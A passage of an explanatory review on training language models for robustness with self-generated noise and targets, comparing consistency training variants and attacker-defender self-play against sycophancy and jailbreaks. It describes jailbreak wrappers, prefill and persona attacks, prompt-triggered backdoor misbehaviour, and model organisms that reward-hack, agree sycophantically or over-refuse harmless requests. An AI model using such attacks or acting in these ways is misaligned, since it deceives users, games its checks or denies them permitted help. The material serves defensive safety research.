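# Robustness training on noise and targets that a language model generates for itself

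## What it means for a model to make its own noise and targets

A language model is robust when it keeps giving a good response after its input changes in a way that should not matter. A typo should not change its answer to an arithmetic question, and neither should a user's remark that the answer is probably 5. Some models adopt the user's mistaken belief, which researchers call sycophancy. Others refuse a plain request for help with a bomb but comply when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses that example to introduce jailbreaking, getting a model to break its rules by wrapping a forbidden request in other text. Models that read web pages or email also face prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in the material and the model obeys them.

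To make a model robust, developers usually train it on altered inputs paired with the responses it should still give. The clean prompt is the input without the misleading or hostile material. A perturbation, or noise, is any change to the input that should not change what counts as a good response, such as a typo or a hostile instruction. Adding it to the clean prompt gives the perturbed prompt, which some papers call the wrapped prompt. The target is the response the model learns to give to the perturbed prompt. People can write all of this by hand, but in a growing family of schemes, the model or a copy of it generates the perturbations, the targets or both.

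Two kinds of training are common in these schemes. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt with a complete response and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that response more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several attempts of its own, a judge scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. The judge can be a program that checks an answer, a classifier that sorts text into safe and unsafe, or another language model with a list of criteria. Data are on-policy when the current version of the model produced them, as in most reinforcement learning. With either method, developers should measure the outcome on held-out tests, which use questions, attacks or whole types of task kept out of training, because a model can do well on material it has practised without having learned anything that carries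 over.

Those tests mostly use two measures. One is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the model misbehave, so lower is better. Its exact definition varies between papers. Irpan and colleagues count how often a model complies with harmful requests. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, counts a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds, and plots the rate against the number of tries. The difference can be large. An attack that works one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65 percent of the time.

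A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. They use test sets made up of these requests, including XSTest. Irpan and colleagues caution that such requests are rarer in ordinary use than in the test set, so a rise in over-refusal there overstates what a typical user would notice.

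### Four choices that every scheme makes

Someone or something has to write the perturbation, and the same goes for the target. A third choice concerns the judge. The last is whether the writers and the judge stay as they were at the start or change as training goes on. Four common schemes settle these matters differently:

| Scheme | Who writes the perturbation | Who writes the target | Who judges | What changes during training |
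|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human dataset | People, in advance | People, or an older model | People, when they approve the data | Only the model in training |
| Consistency training | People or templates, sometimes with a model's paraphrases | The model, answering the clean prompt | Nobody during training; a filter may screen the data first | The model; its stored targets usually stay fixed |
| Single-model self-play | The model, in the role of attacker | Nobody in advance; the model's better-scoring defences are reinforced | Usually a separate classifier | Both roles at once, since they share weights |
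| Separately trained attacker | A second model | Nobody in advance; the defender's better-scoring responses are reinforced | Usually a separate classifier | The attacker, and in co-training the defender too |

Consistency training means training a model to respond to a perturbed prompt as it responds to the clean one. It is less automatic than "self-supervised" suggests, since people still have to supply the clean prompts, design the alterations and build the filters that remove prompts on which the model already behaves badly, as Irpan and colleagues point out. A filter that controls which self-generated material enters the training data is called a gate.

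In single-model self-play, the same weights act as attacker or defender, depending on the instruction. The attacker writes hostile perturbations, and the defender must respond well despite them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built their Self-RedTeam system this way in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, instead keep two models and update them in turn, arguing that one set of weights cannot serve opposed objectives without conflict. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also describes a game between two language models, and adds that a dedicated attacker is useful because developers can reuse it to test other systems.

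Training with a separate attacker is a game only if both the attacker and the defender learn. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) notes that some methods train only the attacker, against a fixed defender, while co-training improves both. An attacker trained against a fixed defender learns the weaknesses of that model. In co-training, those weaknesses change as the defender learns, so the attacker has to keep looking for new ones.

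In the strict sense, "self-play" is training in which copies or roles of a model generate each other's training data, usually with opposed rewards. The roles may be an attacker and a defender, or a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. In the loose sense, the word covers almost any training on a model's own output, including methods for refining data or matching human preferences that have no attacker and defender. Liu and colleagues list several of these methods under the same heading as their own game. Consistency training is self-play only in the loose sense, because it has no opponent whose success depends on the model's failure.

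### One training step, from question to update

In a post accompanying their paper, Irpan and colleagues explain how consistency training works using a multiple-choice question that asks what 2 + 2 is and offers the options (A) 5 and (B) 4.

The developer first gives the model the question alone. The model replies "(B)", and the developer stores that reply as the target. The developer then builds the perturbed prompt by putting a user's opinion before the same question: "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The opinion doesn't change the arithmetic, so the good answer is still (B). *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) calls such an opinion a cue, meaning text that points to one option without giving valid evidence for it.

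The developer then gives the model the perturbed prompt and computes the probability of the stored reply. Suppose the opinion has lowered the probability of "(B)" to 0.4. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 0.92. An algorithm calculates how each weight affects the loss and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. If repeated updates raise the probability of "(B)" to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. For a longer reply, the loss is summed over all its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time, so the model can learn to reproduce a whole chain of reasoning as well as a single-letter answer.

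The procedure runs over many such pairs and never uses an answer key. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), who introduced this recipe in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, count that as an advantage because it allows training on questions whose correct reasoning nobody can supply. But without a key, if the model had answered "(A)" to the clean question, the update would have worked the same way, and the developer would have stored a wrong target and trained the model to stick to it.

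### Two objectives in symbols

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general aim of consistency training as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\,f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a prompt, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two versions of the prompt or two ways of sampling a response. The function $f_\theta$ selects what must agree, such as the output text or the internal activations, and $d$ measures the disagreement. Training lowers the average disagreement $\mathcal{L}$. The formula contains no term for truth, and a model that gave the same answer to every question would bring $\mathcal{L}$ to zero.

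The worked example avoids that particular shortcut by freezing one side of the comparison. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before training and $q(\tilde{x}\mid x)$ the source of perturbed prompts $\tilde{x}$. The objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\right].$$

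The method perturbs a clean prompt, samples a target $y$ from the old model's response to the clean version, and trains the new model to make that target probable under the perturbed version. Giving every question the same answer no longer works, because the frozen targets differ from question to question. The objective is lowest when the new model responds to the perturbed prompt as the old model responded to the clean one, and the perturbation therefore has no influence. Gupta and colleagues note the awkward consequence that a cue should lose its influence even when it names the right answer.

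Self-play between attacker and defender has a different form. In simplified notation, the objective of Liu and colleagues is

$$\min_{A}\,\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{u\sim A}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim D(\cdot\mid u)}\left[r(u,v)\right].$$

The attacker's policy $A$ is its probability distribution over prompts $u$, and the defender's policy $D$ is its distribution over responses $v$ to the prompt it receives. The judge $r$ gives each pair a score between −1 and 1. The defender's objective is to raise the expected score, and the attacker's is to lower it. In a typical round, the attacker rewrites a short description of a request into a more deceptive prompt. The defender responds to that prompt, the judge scores the exchange, and reinforcement learning updates the attacker, the defender or both.

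Without a safeguard, the defender could win by refusing every prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore also give the attacker harmless requests to disguise as harmful ones, and reward the attacker when the defender refuses one. Wen and colleagues penalise the same mistake with a separate refusal term in the defender's reward. Both methods make over-refusal count against the defender, provided that the judge can tell a harmless request in threatening language from a harmful one.

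### Why developers want models to write the data

One reason to train an attacker is to get more attacks. Companies already train models to resist prompts from human testers, from other language models and from real attacks on their products. Wallace and colleagues argue that such collections are too small, so a model soon overfits to the attack patterns they contain and stays vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. The problem grows as models take on more kinds of work, because each new tool or document a model can read gives an attacker another place to put instructions. A trained attacker can in principle keep producing new cases faster than hired testers can, and aim them at the defender's current weak points. Liu and colleagues also object to the delay when one team attacks a finished model and another then repairs it. The attackers work on faults that the next version may no longer have,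 and the defenders always respond late.

Target answers also become outdated, and Irpan and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Specification staleness occurs when a developer changes its guidelines, say to make refusals less apologetic, but a model trained on stored refusals still learns the old style. Capability staleness occurs when an older, weaker model wrote the answers, so a stronger model learns from worse answers than it could write itself. Generating new targets with the model being trained avoids both problems. The claim about guidelines is true almost by definition, since new clean answers reflect whatever behaviour the developer has just trained. The claim about capability is empirical, and Irpan and colleagues' evidence for it was mixed. Old targets clearly did harm in the sycophancy experiments but not consistently in the jailbreak experiments, where the older model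 was much closer in ability to the new one.

Some errors are also hard for people to catch. A model can follow a user's hint to a wrong answer, then justify it with fluent, apparently sound reasoning that never mentions the hint. Human raters who see only that reasoning may approve it. Chua and colleagues can train against this fault without judging the reasoning, because they compare the model's behaviour with and without the hint.

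### Three ancestors

The min-max form comes from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that prepares for the worst case and goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the middle of the twentieth century. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to image classifiers, which tiny changes to a picture can fool even when a human eye cannot see the difference. Their objective is

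$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

For each image $x$ with true label $y$, an inner search looks through a set $S$ of allowed changes for the change $\delta$ that raises the classifier's loss $L$ most. Training then lowers the loss on the altered image. The set $S$ has an exact definition, for example that no pixel's value may change by more than a fixed amount, and the label comes from the dataset. Language has no ready counterpart to either. Even a small edit to a sentence, such as adding the word "not", may reverse the correct answer. Even with both an exact $S$ and known labels, the results on images were uneven. Against the strongest attacks in the study, the best model classified over 89 percent of handwritten digits correctly but only 46 percent of the small photographs in a harder dataset.

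Consistency training descends from consistency regularisation, a technique for learning from few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on two losses at once. The first was the ordinary loss on labelled examples. The second measured how far the classifier's prediction for an altered unlabelled example was from the prediction that a fixed copy of its current weights made for the original. Text was often altered by back-translation, in which a program translated an English review into French and back to produce a paraphrase. With 20 labelled film reviews, the method reached an error rate of 4.20 percent, lower than the best earlier model's, which had been trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

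Xie and colleagues explain the gain by picturing examples as points, with a line between two points if an alteration can turn one into the other. A known label can then spread along the lines to every connected point. This works if the alterations preserve the correct label, and it needs fewer labels if they are diverse enough to link distant examples. An alteration that changed the correct label would join a favourable review to a hostile one and carry the wrong label across. Later consistency training for language models often drops the labelled examples and relies on the model's own answers to clean inputs, so a mistaken answer can spread in the same way.

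Self-play comes from programs that learned board games. In the early 1990s, a backgammon program at IBM learned from 1.5 million games against itself and came close to the best human players. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe a later program, AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero started from random moves, was given only the rules of each game, and within 24 hours reached a superhuman level in chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. The rules determined the score of every game, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, so AlphaZero could not make a loss count as a win.

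Unlike chess, a conversation has no rules that determine who won. A classifier or another language model usually judges whether a reply is harmful, or whether a disguised request is actually harmless, and either can be wrong. A player that finds the judge's errors earns reward for them just as it would for playing well. The closest substitute for the rules of chess is grounding, which ties a reward or label to something outside the model. For example, a program can check whether the defender revealed a number it was told to keep secret, but it is much harder to write a program that checks whether advice is harmful.

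### Four premises that can fail separately

The case for letting a model write its own noise and targets rests on four premises.

1. The model's own answer to a clean input is worth copying. Africa and Mani put the objection briefly: a model can be consistently helpful, but it can also be consistently sycophantic or deceptive. If the clean answer is bad, perfect noise and unlimited computing power will only make the bad answer harder to dislodge.

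2. The noise that the model writes resembles the noise it will meet, and it leaves the right answer unchanged. A sound clean answer does not help if the attacker's prompts look nothing like those of real attackers. Nor does it help if the "noise" carried information, as when a user's correction was correct and training taught the model to disregard it.

3. Repeating the loop does not narrow or corrupt the data. One round of self-generated training may do no harm while many rounds do. Rare content can vanish from the data, and accuracy after it, a decline known as model collapse. During reinforcement learning a model's outputs can also become nearly deterministic, which researchers call entropy collapse, and an attacker in that state stops finding new attacks. A gate can keep bad items out, but it cannot restore variety that the model no longer produces.

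4. More compute buys robustness to inputs that nobody trained on. A loop can run for a long time on sound targets and varied, realistic noise, and still produce a defender that resists only the sort of attack its own attacker writes. The attack success rate during training cannot reveal this. It takes held-out attacks, and preferably some from people or models that had no part in the loop.

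## The model's clean answer as the training target

In the simplest scheme, people write the perturbations and the model supplies only the targets. Chua and colleagues named their version bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) after the biasing text they added to each question. Irpan and colleagues applied BCT to jailbreaks as well as sycophancy, and compared it with their own method, which uses the model's internal activations as targets instead of its words.

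### Copying the words

BCT follows the steps of the earlier 2 + 2 example, but before fine-tuning it filters out pairs that would teach the wrong behaviour. Irpan and colleagues trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data. They call the procedure consistency training only if the targets come from the model being trained, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning if the responses come from any other model.

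The filter matters most for jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and wrapped them in role-play instructions, adversarial prefixes and suffixes, or long lists of harmless requests. They kept a pair only if the model refused the plain request and complied with the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model refused to begin with. Each example has a wrapper that works on that particular model and a refusal as its target. However, the set contains no prompts that look dangerous but should be answered, so it trains the model only to refuse.

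### Copying the activations

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on a model's internal activations. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has a vector of numbers, called its activations, that later layers use and add to. These activations also depend on the tokens that came before. If a user gives an opinion before asking a question, the activations on the question differ from those on the same question in the clean prompt. ACT trains the model to remove that difference.

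Irpan and colleagues first tested whether a model would resist a user's wrong suggestion if they removed the suggestion's effect on its activations. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, questions with a wrong suggestion attached, and replaced its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model then avoided the wrong suggestion 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent normally. Replacing the activations in a single layer raised the figure only to 65 percent, so the suggestion evidently affects the answer through many layers.

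Overwriting requires the clean prompt, which a deployed model doesn't have. ACT therefore trains the weights to produce the clean activations from the perturbed prompt. In the notation used earlier, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde{x}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x})-\operatorname{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big)\right\|^2\right].$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation vector at token position $t$ and layer $l$, and the loss averages the squared distance over layers and matching positions. If the clean vector were (1.0, 2.0) and the perturbed one (1.3, 1.6), the squared distance would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the clean activations as fixed numbers, so training can reduce the distance only by changing how the model processes the perturbed prompt.

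Comparing positions makes sense only where the two prompts contain the same token. When Irpan and colleagues trained on all positions, the model's behaviour diverged, so they restricted the loss to the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. In the arithmetic example from the previous section, that run is the question and its two options, since the user's opinion comes first. If a jailbreak adds text after the request, the shared ending can shrink to a single end-of-text marker. ACT then trains on far fewer positions, although it still reduced such jailbreaks.

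### What the two methods achieved

Irpan and colleagues tested four open-weight Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model from 2025, with its reasoning mode off. For each method, they tried several learning rates and kept the model that best balanced safety and usefulness.

The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well. The test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. Gemma 3 27B resisted the suggestion on 67.8 percent of questions before training, 79.5 percent after BCT and 80.1 percent after ACT, and its accuracy on questions without a suggestion did not fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve because it already resisted 86.0 percent of the time. BCT raised this to 89.2 percent, while ACT made no clear difference.

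The methods produced different results on jailbreaks. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests in jailbreak wrappers. XSTest and the part of WildJailbreak used here contain harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | ClearHarm: attacks that succeed | WildguardTest: attacks that succeed | XSTest: harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak: harmless requests answered |
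|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Refusals from an older model | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model towards one response and away from another. Here the preferred response was the model's answer to the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its answer to the perturbed prompt. This method stopped about as many attacks as BCT, but Gemini 2.5 Flash performed worse on sycophancy after the training than before it.

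Averaged over the two tests of each kind, attacks succeeded 5.7 percent of the time after BCT and 38.1 percent after ACT, compared with 57.5 percent without training. The model answered 75.5 percent of benign requests after BCT and 88.3 percent after ACT, compared with 93.8 percent without training. At these rates, if a service received 1,000 jailbreak attempts and 1,000 harmless requests that look dangerous, a model trained with BCT would stop 324 more attacks than one trained with ACT but wrongly refuse 128 more harmless requests. With ten times as many of these harmless requests, it would wrongly refuse 1,280 more, about four for every additional attack stopped. A developer worried about weapons might accept that, but the operator of a pharmacy's help line probably would not.

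The benign answer rates are imprecise because the two sets of harmless requests together hold only 191 prompts. The 95 percent interval for BCT's rate runs from 66.5 to 83.8 percent. The rule for choosing among training runs also favoured strong refusal, and some BCT runs with other settings lost less helpfulness but gained less safety. To compare the methods in isolation, Irpan and colleagues left out the usual remedy for over-refusal, which is to mix in harmless prompts with helpful answers. They expect it would fix most of the problem, but did not test this.

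The fall to 2.9 percent on ClearHarm is also for one model and a mixture of jailbreaks, some of which appeared in training. On Gemma 3 4B, the same method only reduced the rate from 88.8 to 33.7 percent.

ACT and BCT affected the model differently. BCT moved the clean and perturbed activations in Gemma 3 4B further apart during training, while ACT barely raised the probability of the stored responses. A model can therefore learn to give the clean answer without processing the perturbed prompt as if it were clean. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash with both losses gave 6.6 and 75.7 percent, about the same as BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the BCT gradient outweighed the much smaller one from ACT.

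### Do fresh targets matter?

The sycophancy tests support the claim that stale targets are harmful. Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues' original experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on plain MMLU questions dropped from 90.3 to 66.4 percent, and the model became more sycophantic. BCT on the same questions kept accuracy at 89.1 percent. The damage was smaller on the other models, and the old answers made almost no difference on Gemma 2 27B.

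For the jailbreak tests, the stale refusals came from the previous model generation, Gemma 2 for Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Gemma 3 4B, training on stale targets reduced ClearHarm attack success to 3.9 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for fresh targets, but the model refused more harmless requests. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, stale targets instead let more attacks through than fresh ones but kept the model noticeably more willing to answer harmless requests in WildJailbreak.

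Irpan and colleagues suspect that the gap in ability between neighbouring generations was too small to do harm, and that the result may also depend on how ability is measured. When they tested the jailbreak-trained models on MMLU, stale targets lowered the scores of all three models, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points, which is close to the margin of error. GPT-3.5-Turbo also came from another company and wrote in another style, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the targets' age from that of their different source and style. Irpan and colleagues ask whether staleness is a matter of ability, style or something else.

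The evidence is enough to justify warning against copying a much weaker model, but not to show that a developer must regenerate every target with each release. No experiment separately tested the effect of changing the guidelines.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

Even fresh targets go stale during BCT, because the stored responses stay fixed as the weights change. BCT also trains the model to continue text that began well, but in use the model continues its own text, which may have begun by deferring to the user. The BCT data has no examples of recovering from such a start.

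Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced the stored responses with scoring. Their method, OPCT, uses two copies of one model. The student, whose weights change, receives the perturbed prompt and writes a response. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, receives the clean prompt and writes nothing. It only assigns a probability to each token of the student's response. Training then lowers

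$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPCT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde{x}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}\left[\sum_t\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})}{p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}\right],$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. The sum estimates the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's on text that the student itself produces. Suppose the user's opinion leads the student to answer "(A)" with probability 0.6, while the teacher gives "(A)" only 0.05. The logarithm of the ratio is about 2.5, and the update makes "(A)" less likely. If the student instead answers "(B)", at 0.4 against the teacher's 0.95, the logarithm is about −0.9 and "(B)" becomes more likely. The same happens inside the reasoning. A sentence such as "the user is confident it's D" gets a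 low probability from a teacher whose prompt mentions no confident user.

Han and colleagues compared OPCT with BCT on multiple-choice questions, using three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the models chose the wrong answer the user had suggested 15.4 percent of the time before training, 11.2 percent after BCT and 8.1 percent after OPCT. The models would have made some of these mistakes anyway. Subtracting the rate at which each model chose the same wrong answer without the suggestion leaves 9.7, 5.5 and 2.4 percentage points. By this measure, OPCT removed about three quarters of the suggestion's influence and BCT a little under half.

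One question about risk factors for lung cancer included a remark that a leading expert favoured a wrong option. After BCT, Qwen3-8B used a known medical trial to identify the correct answer in its reasoning, but then chose the expert's answer. After OPCT, it cited the trial and answered correctly.

For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests in role-play wrappers. On 100 new requests in the same style, both methods reduced attack success to between 0 and 4 percent. The methods differed more against an adaptive attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model in turn. With 40 tries at each of 83 requests it had not practised on, the attacker succeeded on 94 to 100 percent of them against undefended models and at most 1.2 percent after OPCT. For BCT, the paper's detailed results put attack success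 at 17 and 12 percent for two Qwen models, while the main text gives 12 and 4 percent. OPCT did better on either set of figures. The attacker started from examples of the same role-play style that the defended models had trained on, so this tested new requests more than new kinds of attack.

The third model, gpt-oss-20b, resisted every adaptive attack after BCT, but its score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 90.6 to 6.8 percent. OPCT kept that score at 88.4. On Qwen3-8B, OPCT did more damage than the "minimal" degradation in the paper's title suggests. It reduced the mathematics score from 80.8 to 59.2 percent and the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 57.1 to 37.9. BCT lowered the mathematics score about as much and the science score much more.

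It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from on-policy training. In the jailbreak runs, BCT made five to nine passes over its 100 prompts at ten times OPCT's learning rate, whereas Irpan and colleagues made one pass over about ten times as many examples. Some of BCT's collapse could be due to overtraining. The sycophancy runs are better evidence, since BCT made only one pass over about 12,000 pairs for gpt-oss-20b and still lowered that model's scores on three ability tests by 15 to 35 points, compared with about 7 for OPCT. Han and colleagues did not compare OPCT with direct preference optimisation.

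The paper also reversed the method by giving the teacher more information than the student. The teacher's prompt included a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the student received only a parent's request for a snack recipe. Training therefore pushed the student to recall the fact without being given it. On safety facts from areas not covered in training, OPCT beat supervised fine-tuning with two models and tied with the third. Although the teacher's prompt said to answer helpfully and not refuse, the trained student in the paper's example declined to give a recipe.

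OPCT is also slower, because the student must generate new responses at every step. Three BCT runs for jailbreaks took about 20 minutes of computing in total, while three OPCT runs took about 16 hours. As with BCT, the student can do no better than the teacher does with the clean prompt.

### Matching other parts of the network

BCT and ACT leave open which part of the model should stay the same. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests two other parts, the attention block and the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each layer of a language model has both. The attention block sets how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the MLP transforms each token's vector separately. Attention consistency training compares how attention is spread in the clean and perturbed prompts, and its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of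 the difference between two probability distributions. MLP consistency training compares the vectors inside the MLP by cosine distance, which depends on their directions but not their lengths. For the two short vectors in the ACT example, the cosine distance is about 0.02.

Gautam and colleagues then tested the four methods on more kinds of failure. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is how", and the model continues from there. In a persona attack, the prompt lists harmless biographical facts that together fit someone like Hitler, and the model begins to answer as that person. In a third test, the model's answers are rejected 20 times in a row, after which some Gemma models write replies that sound distressed. The last test uses models fine-tuned on harmful advice under a special system prompt. This confines the bad behaviour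 to conversations with that prompt, but restoring the prompt later brings it back.

The table gives the percentage of bad outcomes, so lower is better. The first row instead gives the influence of a user's wrong suggestion relative to the untrained model.

| Failure | No consistency training | BCT | ACT | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, relative influence | 100 | 78 | 4 | 19 | 2 |
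| Jailbreaks (ClearHarm) | 35 | 36 | Unclear | 37 | 27 |
| Prefill attack, added compliance (Llama 3.1 8B) | 52 | 0 | 50 | Reported only with BCT | 46 |
| Harmful persona adopted | 93 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
| Distressed replies after 20 rejections | 62 | 0 | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Misalignment when the special prompt returns | 29–40 | Near 0 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The internal methods work when a wrapper changes how the model processes a question that also appears in the clean prompt. They fail on prefills because a token's activations depend only on earlier tokens, and the attacker's words come after the prompt. The prompt's activations are therefore identical with and without the attack, so a loss that compares them provides no training signal. A conversation with 20 rejections poses a different problem, because most of it has no counterpart in the clean prompt. BCT avoids both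 problems by training directly on the response.

BCT's targets in these tests were not entirely the model's own. For prefills, Gautam and colleagues added a small loss on refusals from a public dataset. For the rejection test, they had a Gemini model rewrite some of the targets to fit the tone. The test with the special system prompt is a purer case of training on the model's own answers. Fewer than 200 responses per model, sampled without that prompt, were enough to remove nearly all the misbehaviour it triggered, while an equally light round of ordinary instruction training removed only part of it.

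The weak results for BCT on sycophancy and jailbreaks conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, who found large gains on some of the same models. Gautam and colleagues trained small add-on weight matrices, whereas Irpan and colleagues tuned the attention weights themselves and searched for the best learning rate. That might explain the conflict, but nobody has tested it. ACT's jailbreak result is unclear because the paper lists scores in one table but says in another that the test was never run. The attention method cut attack success on Gemma 3 27B from 49 to 24 percent but raised it on Qwen3-4B from 6 to 27 percent, a failure that its average obscures.

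Success on one test of sycophancy did not guarantee success on another. On a separate set of questions about political and philosophical opinions, the untrained models sided with the user 90 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected without sycophancy. Models trained with each of the four methods still did so 78 to 84 percent of the time on average.

In Gemma 3 4B, the three internal methods moved the activations in similar directions despite their different losses, while BCT moved them in an unrelated direction. This fits Irpan and colleagues' finding that BCT and ACT do not lower each other's losses. Gautam and colleagues also combined pairs of internal methods, either alternating between them or applying one after the other, but the combinations rarely beat the better of the two methods alone.

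### Does training on one threat help with another?

Gautam and colleagues found some transfer on Gemma 3 27B. MLP training on sycophancy alone reduced the extra compliance caused by prefills from 52 to 34 percent. It had almost no effect on ordinary jailbreaks, and it made the model's replies to repeated rejection sound more distressed.

BCT on jailbreak data cut the influence of users' wrong suggestions by more than half and nearly eliminated the distressed replies, but jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often, 51 percent of the time instead of 49. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore cannot explain these improvements. They may have been a general effect of further fine-tuning. In the rejection experiment, instruction training on unrelated examples also reduced distress on mathematics puzzles, though by less, and the transfer experiment had no such control.

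The most alarming transfer result may be a labelling error. Gautam and colleagues report that a ClearHarm score rose from 0.49 to 0.87 after BCT on the rejection data. In the main text, they label this score the attack success rate and explain that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging when it should refuse. In the appendix, they label it the refusal rate and present the rise as a large gain in safety. The two readings imply opposite advice about whether this training is safe to use.

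The persona tests on the same model have no such ambiguity. BCT on the rejection data raised the average alignment score from 53 to 63 out of 100 when the biographical facts came before the question, but lowered it from 78 to 48 when they came after.

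## When the model's own answer is a bad target

Consistency training teaches a model to repeat what it does on the clean prompt, including its mistakes. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right when the user suggests no answer. When the user suggests a wrong answer, the model switches to it on 30 of those 90 questions and gets only 60 right. When the user suggests the correct answer, the model switches to it on 6 of the 10 questions it would otherwise miss and gets 96 right. Training then makes the model answer exactly as it would with no suggestion, so it gets 90 right in both cases.

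| | Before training | After, without a filter | After, with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets in the training data | – | 10 of 100 | 2 of 87 |
| Right answers, clean prompt | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Right answers, user suggests a wrong answer | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Right answers, user suggests the correct answer | 96 | 90 | 90 |

Wrong suggestions no longer do any harm, but correct ones no longer help, so the model still makes its ten original errors whatever the suggestion. The filter in this example removes eight of the ten wrong answers, along with five right ones. Filtering makes the data cleaner but leaves the scores the same, because it removes bad targets without supplying good ones, and the model still learns to ignore the suggestion on every question.

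Filtering helps more when the errors share a pattern, such as agreeing with the user, because training on many examples of a pattern can strengthen it. The filter also needs a way to recognise errors. A classifier can usually tell a refusal from compliance, but it can't identify wrong answers to questions that nobody knows how to answer.

### Training models that already misbehave

Africa and Mani, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the errors do share a pattern. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. They made 108 by fine-tuning seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, giving each organism one of four faults.

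Reward hacking means passing a test without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that just contains the expected outputs. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training. Here the models trained on risky financial advice and then answered unrelated test questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. For the spurious correlation, the models learned to treat any mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign of a good rating. The sycophantic models trained on about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was correct and the model confirmed it. They then tended to confirm wrong answers too.

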